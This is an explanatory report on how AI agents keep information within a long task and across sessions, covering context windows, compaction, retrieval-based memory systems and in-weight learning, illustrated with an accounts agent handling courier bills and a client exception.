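# Working memory and continual learning in AI agents

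## What separates remembering something in context from learning it?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps, such as opening a file, working on it and checking the result. In most agents, the model itself does not change from one job to the next. Researchers who study agent memory try to carry information between jobs, while those who study continual learning try to make the agent better at its work while it is in use. The two fields overlap a good deal, but their researchers disagree about what counts as "learning".

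### The parts of an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI publication Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them little by little until the network's output becomes useful. Everything the model can do unaided is stored in these weights. Developers may later fine-tune the model, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines as training it further on additional data. They normally freeze the weights once the model is in public use, so a user who praises a chatbot's answer doesn't change them.

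Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the text a model can read at once, including its own answer. Osmani's *Context Window* puts a token at roughly three quarters of a word, so a 200,000-token window holds about 150,000 words. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as a "working memory", separate from the text used in training, and says that accuracy and recall drop as it fills.

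The model itself only produces text. A program called the scaffold calls the model, gives it tools and controls what enters its context. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a calculator as an example of what a scaffold might add. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists the scaffold's parts: a system prompt (fixed text that precedes every call to the model), code that passes the model's requests to the right tools, and code that turns its response into a final answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead defines an agent by its behaviour, as an AI that plans, handles tasks with uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The list of parts is more useful for questions about memory, because each part is a place where a change could be made.

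A model given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task will often do the next one correctly. This is called in-context learning, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of the field's open problems, stresses how odd it is that the model can do this without any change to its weights.

### One correction to the accounts

Suppose an agent does a firm's monthly accounts. In March it files a courier bill under office overheads. The finance manager tells it once that the firm charges clients for couriers, so these bills belong under the direct costs of client work. The agent moves the entry. How it files courier bills in April depends on whether and where the correction was stored.

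The simplest case is that the correction stays in the conversation. It takes effect at once, and the agent files the remaining courier bills for March properly, because the manager's sentence is in the context window and feeds into every later step. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that this effect is closer to a weight change than it looks. In the networks they analyse, running the model with the extra context gives the same result as running it without that context on slightly different weights. The algebra for a single layer is short. Let W be the layer's weights, a its input when the correction is absent, and a′ its input when the correction is present. Then

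Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

But no file stores ΔW. Without the correction in the context, a′ reverts to a and ΔW becomes zero. The April session starts with an empty context window, so the courier bill goes to overheads again. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

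Now suppose the scaffold saves a note, "courier bills are a direct cost", and places it in the context when the April session starts. The correction has outlasted the conversation, but the weights haven't changed since March. The April result depends on the note existing, the scaffold finding it among the others (retrieval), and the model applying it. Because the note mentions only couriers, the model may not correctly classify a taxi fare that the firm also charges to a client. If the note included the manager's reason, the model could probably infer how to treat the taxi fare.

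Third, someone could fine-tune the model, most likely on a batch of examples built from the correction. The agent can then file the courier bill properly in April without a note in its context. It may also get the taxi right, or it may go too far and charge ordinary postage to clients, when the firm pays for that itself. If the firm stops charging couriers to clients in June, somebody has to train the model again or go back to an older copy, because there is no note to delete. The training may also cause mistakes if the same model keeps the books of other firms that treat couriers as an overhead.

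How long a change lasts does not determine whether it improves the agent's work, so permanence is not enough reason to call the last of these three learning. A note can last for years without helping anyone if the scaffold never retrieves it, and a bad training run can leave the agent permanently worse at accounts. The correction improved March's books even though it was lost at the end of the month.

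### Four places to keep an experience

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a long framework paper, includes stored activations among four places where an agent's experience can persist, along with the visible context (such as a conversation), external records (such as notes) and parameters (the weights).

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it reads, using another set of numbers called weights. A scaffold could save the model's activations after it has read the March ledger and the manager's correction, then load them in April so the model doesn't have to read both again. A common form of this saved state is the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for each token. But nobody at the firm could open the saved file and find the courier rule in it, and a different model could not use the file at all.

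The paper sorts memories by where they are physically stored, regardless of how they appear in use. A note that the scaffold copies into the prompt is still an external record, since the original persists in a file. A key-value cache moved to disk still counts as stored activations, because only the original model can process it. This classification seems right, because otherwise every note would become "context" when the agent read it, and the differences in the table below, which mostly follow *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, would be less clear.

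| Where the correction sits | Speed of writing | Lifespan | Inspection | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible context | Almost immediate | The session, or less if a summary drops it | Easy: it is plain text | Easy: remove the text |
| Stored activations | Fast if saved straight from reading; slower in designs that train them | As long as the file and the matching model both exist | Hard: arrays of numbers | Easy for the whole file, hard for one fact |
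| External records | Fast: one entry in a file or database | Across sessions, until someone changes the record | Easy for text, harder for numerical indexes | Easy for one record, harder once other records build on it |
| Parameters | Slow: needs optimisation and suitable training data | Until later training overwrites it | Hard: mostly by testing behaviour | Hard for one item; restoring an old copy also loses later changes |

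Parameters look like the worst choice on nearly every count in the table, but they have an advantage at the time of use. A model that has learned the courier rule can apply it without searching for it or using tokens on it, and it may apply the rule to cases unlike the one that prompted the training. An external record takes little effort to write, but the agent has to find it and use tokens to read it each time it needs the rule.

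External records can fail in a way the table doesn't show. By December the courier note may sit among thousands of others, and if newer entries always rank above it in the search, it never reaches the context window. The framework paper calls this functional forgetting. The record is intact, but the agent behaves as if it had never existed. So a firm that keeps its corrections in files avoids the damage that weight updates can do to older abilities, but it has to make sure the agent can still find those corrections as the files accumulate. Deletion also gets harder with more records. If the scaffold has already merged several notes into a general summary about client costs, deleting the courier line in June may leave the old rule in the summary.

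*Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (2026) argues that retrieval works well for looking up facts, but that selected experience should be written into parameters when behaviour has to hold up without the relevant text in view. In accounting, for example, an agent would look up a supplier's bank details, while the habit of asking who finally pays for a purchase could be trained into the weights. The paper promotes its own method for such training, so it may overstate how much belongs in the weights. A position paper by Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026), proposes a similar arrangement, which came out of a seminar of continual learning researchers. New experience would first go into a long-term store that the agent can consult at once, and training during occasional quiet periods would distil the useful part into the model.

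### What counts as learning

Recent work on AI safety informally defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, meaning while it is in real use. This test is easy to meet and close to yes-or-no. An agent is an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it also updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates, and avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The updates can change the weights, the context, a memory store, the scaffold or the tools.

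By this test, the accounts agent with a saved note already qualifies. It would be a poor example if the finance manager had to write every note by hand, because people work slowly and have limited attention. Persistence is also a matter of degree. A correction only has to last as long as it is useful, so a single session kept open for months might be persistent enough for some jobs. The definition also distinguishes two kinds of loss that people often confuse. One is reverting to an earlier state, as when the April session starts empty. The other is a new update overwriting an old ability, as when training on courier bills makes the agent worse at handling sales tax.

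Many people would not call the note-keeping agent a learner. The publication Transformer says learning happens when a model updates its weights, and likens a chatbot's saved memories to the tattoos of the amnesiac hero in the film *Memento*, who can only check his notes. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) defend this narrow usage most fully, in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They divide everything that can change an agent's output into changes to its adaptive state, θ (weights, added trainable parts, learned policies), and changes to its context, C. An agent that only files notes has θₜ = θ₀ in every session t. They compare its notes to a diary, where a person has to look up a lesson that they could use anywhere if they had absorbed it.

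This view suggests a useful test, which is to remove the note and see what the agent can still do. Without its note, the accounts agent can do nothing new, however good its April books were.

Xu and colleagues also argue that storing examples in context can require more of them than training does, and they prove a theorem about the difference. Suppose 40 features can bear on an invoice (foreign currency, part payment, a charge passed to a client) and the right treatment depends on which two occur together. That makes 780 pairs. Suppose also that the frozen model, with stored examples in view, gets 60% of unseen pairs right, and the firm wants 95% overall. If the store covers a share s of the pairs, accuracy is at most s + 0.6(1 − s), so reaching 95% requires s to be at least 0.875, or 683 stored cases. For a model that trains on examples, the number needed grows with the complexity of the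 underlying rule, so far fewer cases could be enough if the rule is simple.

The result depends heavily on that 60%. If the frozen model can infer the rule from its context and reach 95% on unseen pairs, the theorem does not apply, as Xu and colleagues state. A note that records the manager's reason as well as the one courier bill could be enough for the model to do this. The theorem also assumes that the training method finds the rule. In the earlier experiments that Xu and colleagues review, retrieval did better on some tasks and training on others. They did not test a leading model with equal computing power for both methods.

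Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, argued for the broad usage in December 2025. It said that an agent consists of weights plus context. Two copies of one model with different instructions, documents and histories can behave as two different agents, so editing that text changes the agent as surely as editing the weights. Letta has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the practical advantages are real. People can read what the agent has picked up, undo it, and carry it over to next year's model, whereas a fine-tuned courier rule stays in the old weights. The broad usage also fits what the firm is paying for. If April's books are right because of what happened in March, the finance manager has little reason to care whether the weights or the context changed.

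A sceptic can object that this is too broad. In the comments on another LessWrong post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one commenter suggests that a model could leave itself notes about where to look when a certain kind of bug recurs. The post's author replies that this would not be adequate for "real" continual learning. The author says a model can, in a trivial sense, do anything through its context window, since it could follow the steps of any program without understanding what the program does.

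Some of the disagreement is only about what "learning" means. Xu and colleagues accept that retrieval was the right thing to ship and that an agent with notes can improve a great deal. Letta expects agents eventually to distil their notes into weights. The remaining question is empirical, and concerns how far an agent can generalize from a rule stored as text to cases the text does not cover.

The broad sense of continual learning is better for agents, provided it requires improvement. In this report, continual learning means lasting changes during deployment that improve later work, wherever they are stored. In-weight learning is the narrow sense, in which those changes are stored in the model's weights or in added trainable parameters. If a courier note is still on file in April but the agent reads and ignores it, the agent has memory without learning. The same is true of fine-tuning that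 doesn't improve the agent's bookkeeping.

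## How does an agent keep track of information during a long task?

An agent closing the March accounts might take several hundred steps, such as opening invoices, searching the ledger and writing to suppliers. The model retains nothing between calls, so at every step the scaffold has to supply the instructions, documents and earlier decisions as context. This context grows as the task continues. Whether the agent still files courier bills correctly at the three-hundredth invoice depends on how well the model uses a long context and on what the scaffold removes when the context window fills up.

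### How a model reads its context

In each of its layers, a model relates each token to earlier ones through a calculation called attention. It multiplies the token's activations by three sets of weights to get three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then searches the text so far by comparing the token's query with the keys of the tokens in that text, and takes information from their values.

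Suppose the model has just reached the word "courier" on an invoice, and the manager's correction is further up in the context. The model multiplies the query for "courier" by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. Each token gets a score, which is higher the better its key matches the query. If q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i and d is the length of each list, the score is

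sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

The model then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)  and  output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first would supply about 94% of the mixture. The next layer takes this mixture as input, so information from the correction can affect how the model interprets the invoice.

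A token can draw only on itself and the text before it, so its keys and values do not change as more text is added. The computer running the model can therefore store them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. For each new token, the model computes a query, key and value, and compares the query with all the stored keys. The cache leaves out old queries because the model does not use them again.

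Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

For each token, the key-value cache stores a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer. Each key or value is a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A single conversation needs 42 GB at 128,000 tokens and 328 GB at a million.

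The cache avoids repeated work, but the model still has to compare each new token with every token before it. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons needed to read it, and reading a million tokens takes about 61 times as many comparisons as reading 128,000.

Developers have found ways to reduce both demands. Most versions of Google's Gemma 4 have five layers that attend only to nearby text for every one that attends to the whole context, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. In one of the models, "nearby" means the last 1,024 tokens, according to *Gemma 4*, a technical guide to the family. The same arrangement would cut the 42 GB in the example to about 7 GB. But most layers could no longer attend directly to a correction 50,000 tokens back, and would depend on the remaining layers to pass it on.

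Sparse attention instead compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced such a model in December, with a window of four million tokens. The company says the computation per token stays constant at any length. Its timings fit that claim fairly well. The model takes 10 seconds to start answering after a million tokens and 45 seconds after four million, compared with about 160 seconds if the time had grown purely quadratically.

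### The advertised window and the usable length

By late 2026, leading models normally had a context window of about a million tokens. All four current Claude models have one, including the cheapest, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports the same size for Google's Gemini 4 family and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives an input limit of 922,000 tokens for Astra, which leaves 128,000 for the answer.

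Long inputs can also be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, but the price doubles for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, according to TrustList. Crossing that threshold raises the cost of reading the input from about $2.18 to about $4.35. Anthropic charges one rate across the full context window of Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin.

The advertised size of a model's context window doesn't measure how much text the model can use well. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes from earlier studies that performance can fall sharply even within the window, depending on the length of the text, the position of the evidence and the complexity of the task.

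The attention formula suggests one reason length matters. Suppose only one token is relevant, and its score is 8 points higher than that of every other token. It gets 75% of the attention weight when there are 1,000 other tokens, but only 3% when there are 100,000. To keep 75% in the longer text, it would need a lead of about 12.6 points. This calculation shows how irrelevant text can reduce the weight on the relevant part, but it can't predict the accuracy of real models, which have many heads and can learn to produce sharper scores.

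A tester could separate the three effects for the accounts agent by putting the courier rule at the top, middle or end of the same ledger, then making the ledger longer, and then adding a second rule that changes how the first applies. The scores companies report for their models usually mix these effects, though they are still informative.

One common test, MRCR, puts several nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce one of its answers, such as the third of several poems about the same animal. OraCore's *Gemma 4 brings 256K context to open models* reports that at 128,000 tokens, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 66.4% and the 26-billion-parameter one scored 44.1%, though both have 256,000-token windows. Without the same models' scores on short conversations, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from length.

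The newest large models do much better on some tests. Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks with contexts of 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. In GraphWalks, the model is given a context filled with links between points in a network and must follow them from a given starting point. This requires combining facts scattered through the text, so a high score is good evidence that long windows are useful for more than finding single sentences.

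GraphWalks is artificial in a way that probably makes it easier for the model. Each link names its two ends exactly, so the model can find the next link by searching for the same string of characters. In contrast, a model applying a rule about courier costs to an invoice for "same-day parcel to client site" has to recognise the connection by meaning, because the invoice doesn't contain the word "courier".

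Subquadratic's own results also vary with the task. Its model scored 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, which mostly tests whether a model can find and trace items planted in a long text. It scored 68% on LongBench v2, which has harder questions about long documents. The two tests differ in length and scoring as well as difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one of these differences.

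CL-bench, from Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether a model can use unfamiliar knowledge after reading it. The material is something the model could not have seen in training, such as the laws of a fictional country or the rules of an invented game. (CL-bench is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether experience on earlier tasks helps with later ones.) Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 1,899 tasks and 31,607 scoring criteria, or about 17 per task. A model must meet all of a task's criteria to solve it. If it met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about 60% of the tasks. An accounts agent has a similar problem when the right treatment of an invoice depends on a dozen details, because the small chances of missing each one add up.

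### Making room in the context

The crudest way to stay within the context window is to drop the oldest text. This is a poor choice for most office work, since the oldest text usually includes the instructions.

A scaffold can instead delete old tool results. When an agent opens a ledger, the whole file may go into the context, although the agent needs only two lines. Anthropic offers a feature that clears old results. Clearing a result does little harm if the agent can open the file again. But if the result was a bank balance at 9 a.m., checking again in the afternoon could give a different number, so the agent should write the first one down before the scaffold clears it.

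Deleting old text also has a cost. In attention, each token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so removing an early passage means recomputing the cached keys and values for everything after it. Providers charge much less for cached text. At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices that TrustList gives, reading 200,000 tokens costs 8 cents from the cache and $1.60 without it. It therefore makes sense to clear many old results at once rather than one at every step.

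Compaction replaces a long stretch of context with a shorter summary. In OpenAI's version, the developer sets a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens. When the context passes that threshold, the server condenses the important state and reasoning into a compacted item and removes older material. The model then continues from there.

Compaction can lose a detail that matters later. Suppose the finance manager writes early in the job, "Charge courier bills to the client, except for Harlow, whose fixed fee already covers delivery." After 200 invoices, none of them for Harlow, the scaffold compacts the context. The summary includes the line "Courier bills are direct costs and are charged to clients". This has been true of every bill so far, and a person might well have left out the exception too. Invoice 231 is for a delivery to Harlow. The agent charges Harlow for it and has no reason to ask the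 manager, because nothing in the summary suggests that a detail is missing.

A larger context window would postpone this problem, and a better summary might avoid it, but whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls compaction irreversible for this reason, although the agent can look up missing details if the scaffold also saves the full conversation in a file. The scaffold could also keep the manager's instructions word for word and summarise only the invoices.

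A person can read an ordinary summary and notice that Harlow is missing. But OpenAI encrypts its compacted item and says that the contents are not meant for people to interpret, so the finance manager would have to ask the agent about Harlow to find out whether the exception was kept. One documented loss involves tools that a developer added during the conversation. OpenAI's automatic compaction keeps them, but if the developer triggers compaction by hand, the compacted item leaves them out and the developer has to supply them again.

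A third method is to give parts of the work to sub-agents, each with its own context window. For example, the main agent could have twelve sub-agents each check one month of bank statements. If each month takes 60,000 tokens to read and each sub-agent sends back a 500-token report, the main agent's context grows by 6,000 tokens instead of 720,000. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work this way, though the model may delegate less often than a developer wants. Google says Gemini 4 Neon can direct sub-agents that run on the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

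Sub-agents save space because the main agent never sees most of what they read, but this also means it can miss connections between their findings. If the firm paid the same invoice in January and again in June, neither payment looks wrong to the sub-agent that reads it. The main agent can catch the duplicate only if both reports mention the invoice number. It also has to tell each sub-agent about the courier rule and the Harlow exception, since they start without its context. So this method works best when the parts of a job are mostly independent.

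### One model with two ways of managing context

In September 2026, the same model got very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depending on how the scaffold handled its context. The benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a human baseline.

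The foundation calls the scaffold a harness, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management. It keeps the model's private reasoning, the text that a model produces before it acts and that users normally don't see, and it uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, with the costs rounded to the nearest $100:

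| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

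The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores on each harness, and they come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high. The model weights are also the same, so how each harness handles context must account for most of the difference.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had lost the plans behind them and had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this truncation with compaction,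 the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

This could explain why reasoning effort affects Astra's score a lot on the Standard harness and only a little on the other. A model that has to reconstruct its plan before every move benefits more from thinking longer than one that still has the plan. The 35.2% score with no reasoning doesn't fit this trend. Perhaps the model put more of its plan into the visible notes because it had no private reasoning to lose, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

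Compaction can't be credited with the whole gain on this evidence, because the adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives a score for each change on its own. Many of the games may have ended before compaction made much difference, in which case the kept reasoning would account for most of the gain. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a model trained differently might gain less. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the settings it recommends because it sells the service, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general point.

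The two organisations disagree about which score should count. ARC Prize wants a minimal harness that treats all companies alike, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings its customers use. The Standard score is better for comparing models, and on that harness Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. The adapter score is more relevant to a firm that wants to know what an agent can do in practice, because the firm would use the model with its context management switched on.

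Astra's improvement on the Standard harness also suggests that models can get better at managing their own working memory. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The model invented a shorthand for each game, and one short line recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. Notes like these leave the model less to reconstruct at its next move.

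All of this happens within one game, so the scores measure working memory and don't show whether the agent would be better at a new game next week. Lost information is also fairly easy to recover in these games. The rules don't change, so what the model learned on the first level still holds on the sixth, and if a summary drops a rule, the model can usually rediscover it by trying a move. But an accounts agent that lost the Harlow exception would have to send Harlow the wrong bill to rediscover it.

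## How do agents carry information from one session to the next?

If the scaffold had copied the Harlow exception into a file when the manager first gave it, compaction couldn't have destroyed it, and the agent would still have it in April. Most agents that remember anything between sessions use external memory like this. Saving the text is easy, but the scaffold also has to find the right note among thousands, and somebody has to change or remove it when it stops being true.

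### The life of one note

Either the agent or a separate program has to decide whether to save the manager's instruction about courier bills and Harlow. Saving everything clutters later searches, but saving too little loses lessons that the agent may never be told again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends saving each note with its source, date and scope. Without these details, the agent's own guess about why a bill was high could turn up months later looking like something the manager said.

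The scaffold then indexes the note so that a search can find it. When a delivery invoice arrives in April, a search brings the note back into the context, and the model can use it if it recognises that the note applies.

In June the firm stops charging clients for couriers. The old rule was correct until then, so the agent should give it an end date and add the new rule beside it. If the agent overwrites the old rule, it can't explain March's invoices to an auditor. But if the manager misread Harlow's contract, the exception was never true, and the agent should correct it and check the invoices that relied on it.

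The scaffold can delete a note, let it expire after a set period, or keep it but rank it lower in searches. Ranking it lower is safest when nobody knows whether the note will matter again, but it wouldn't be enough if Harlow asked the firm to erase its data.

### Events, facts and procedures

The agent could save the manager's correction as an event, "On 12 March the manager moved bill 118 to direct costs, because the firm charges clients for couriers." It could also save it as a fact, "Courier bills are direct costs", or as a procedure, "Before filing a delivery bill, check whether the client's contract covers delivery."

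The event records the circumstances, so the agent can later check what the manager said. It also takes up the most space, and a search may return dozens of similar events. The fact is short and covers every courier bill, but it omits the date and the reason. The procedure affects the agent's actions most directly, and it could even help the agent spot a second client with a contract like Harlow's. However, it depends on the agent being able to find the contracts, and it will fail if the firm moves them.

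Agents can infer facts from repeated events and build procedures from actions that keep working. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* advises keeping links to the original events so that the agent can recover from a bad generalisation.

### Searching the notes

Many agents search by meaning. An encoder, usually a smaller neural network, turns each note into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its training gives texts with similar meanings lists that point in similar directions. The scaffold makes an embedding of the current task too, and measures the angle between the two lists. If q is the embedding of the task and e is that of a note, their similarity is

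cos(q, e) = q·e / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the scaffold saved the manager's instruction as two separate notes. An invoice for Harlow then describes the item as "same-day parcel to client site", and the scaffold searches with that description, whose embedding is (4, 3, 0). The courier rule's embedding is (8, 4, 1), so its similarity to the description is (4×8 + 3×4 + 0×1) / (5×9) = 0.98.

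| Note | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Courier bills are direct costs, charged to clients | (8, 4, 1) | 0.98 |
| Postage is an office overhead | (6, 3, 2) | 0.94 |
| Harlow's fixed fee covers delivery | (6, 2, 3) | 0.86 |
| The rent is due on the first of the month | (2, 3, 6) | 0.49 |

In top-k retrieval, the scaffold copies the k most similar notes into the context. If k is 2, the agent sees the courier rule and the postage rule but not the exception, and it charges Harlow. If k is 3, it gets all the notes it needs. A larger k is safer in this case but brings in more irrelevant text. In *Auto-Dreamer*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a token budget instead of a fixed k, and their scaffold adds notes in ranked order until the budget is full.

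Keyword search looks for the words themselves and gives rare ones more weight. One simple weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of notes and n is the number that contain the word. If 4 of 1,000 notes contain "Harlow" and 200 contain "client", "Harlow" gets a weight of 5.5 and "client" gets 1.6. A keyword search using the whole invoice would put the Harlow notes near the top, but it could miss the courier rule, because the rule uses the word "courier" and the invoice uses "parcel". Running both kinds of search and merging the results makes up for some of the weaknesses of each.

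A graph stores people, companies and other things as points, with labelled links between them. The scaffold could start from Harlow and follow one link to its contract and another to the delivery clause, even if the clause shares no words with the invoice. Some graphs also record when each link was true, which would help with the June change to the courier rule. A model usually has to extract the links from ordinary text, though, and the search can't follow a link that the model missed.

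The agent can also do the searching itself. Anthropic's documentation for its memory tool, as of November 2025, describes a directory that Claude checks before starting a task. Claude can create, read, update and delete files there. An accounts agent might see a file named after Harlow and open it, or search for "delivery" after a search for "courier" finds nothing. This is more flexible than a single ranked search, but each attempt takes another step and more tokens.

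### MemGPT, Mem0, ACE and skill files

MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the context window like a computer's main memory and an outside database like its disk. The context holds fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit, and the recent messages. When the context is about 70% full, the scaffold warns the model, which can then save important details by calling a function. Once the context is full, the scaffold replaces a batch of the oldest messages with a summary. The full messages stay in the database, where the model can search them and page through the results.

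The model could have preserved the Harlow exception by copying it into its notes after the warning, or recovered it by searching the old messages when Harlow's invoice came up. Either way, it would have had to recognise the need to do so.

Mem0 (Chhikara et al., 2025) stores short facts instead of whole conversations. After each exchange, a model extracts facts that seem worth keeping. For each one, the system fetches the most similar facts already in the store, and the model decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. This keeps the store small. But the model works from only the recent conversation and a few similar facts, so it may miss a pattern that spans twenty sessions. Splitting sentences into facts can also separate a rule from its exception.

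ACE (agentic context engineering), introduced in a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a playbook, a growing list of short pieces of advice. One model call attempts a task, another reviews what went right or wrong, and a third proposes additions. Ordinary code then merges them into the list, and each item has counters for how often it helped or harmed. Zhang and colleagues avoid having a model rewrite the whole playbook because a rewrite can lose information. In one of their examples, a single rewrite cut a context from 18,282 tokens to 122. The disadvantage of a playbook is that it takes up more of the context window as it grows.

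Coding agents often use plain instruction files. LangChain's *Continual learning for AI agents* gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example. If a project has a CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code reads it at the start of a session. The file contains instructions such as how to run the tests. OpenAI's Codex uses AGENTS.md in much the same way.

A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which explains how to do one kind of job. At first the agent sees only the skill's name and a short description, and it opens the full file when a task seems to need it. Loading 50 skills of 4,000 tokens each would take 200,000 tokens, while loading 50 descriptions of 100 tokens each would take 5,000. But the agent may never open a good skill if its description is vague.

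People write many of these files by hand, but some agents edit their own. LangChain mentions OpenClaw, an agent whose SOUL.md file changes over time.

### Storing a trained cache in place of text

All of these systems have to reprocess text when they bring it back into context, unless they have cached it. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu et al., 2025) instead proposes training a small key-value cache, called a cartridge, to stand in for a long document while the model's weights stay fixed.

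The obvious way to train one would be to have it predict the document's text, but this mostly teaches it to recite. Instead, a model generates many practice conversations about the document. The training then adjusts the cartridge until the model, with the cartridge loaded, gives nearly the same answers as it would with the document in its context. If D is the relevant part of the document, x is the conversation so far and Z is the cartridge, the training looks for the Z that minimises

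Σ KL( p(· | D, x) ‖ p(· | Z, x) )

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far one set is from the other. The sum runs over every token in the practice conversations.

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that cartridges matched the results of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. That would reduce the 128,000-token cache for the example model in the previous section from 42 GB to about 1.1 GB. But training a cartridge takes time and computing power, so it makes most sense for a document that many people ask about and that rarely changes. It could suit the firm's 300-page expenses manual, but it would be a poor way to store this morning's correction.

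### Consolidation between sessions

A memory store that only grows will collect duplicates and contradictions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design in which the agent uses little compute to add to a log during a session, and a background process reorganises the log while the agent is idle. Some companies call this "dreaming".

Ye and colleagues' system shows what such a process might read and rewrite. After every session, a model adds notes without looking at the existing ones. Every few sessions, another model, the consolidator, reads the new notes and any older ones that the agent has retrieved since the last consolidation. It can also open the transcripts behind them. It then replaces all the notes it read with a new set. Anything it leaves out disappears from the agent's memory, although the transcripts survive. Notes that the agent hasn't used lately stay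 as they are, so the Harlow exception is at more risk after the agent has used it.

Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator by testing how well an agent performed with its notes. For a new set of notes S, the reward is

r = U(S) + α [U(S) − average U(S with some notes hidden)]

where U is the agent's average score on a group of test tasks and α sets how much the second part counts. If the agent scores 0.60 with all the notes and 0.50 on average with some hidden, the bracket is 0.10. Hiding duplicates changes little, so they earn almost nothing, and harmful notes make the bracket negative. A reward like this could undervalue rare exceptions. If none of the test tasks involved Harlow, the consolidator would lose nothing by dropping Harlow's note.

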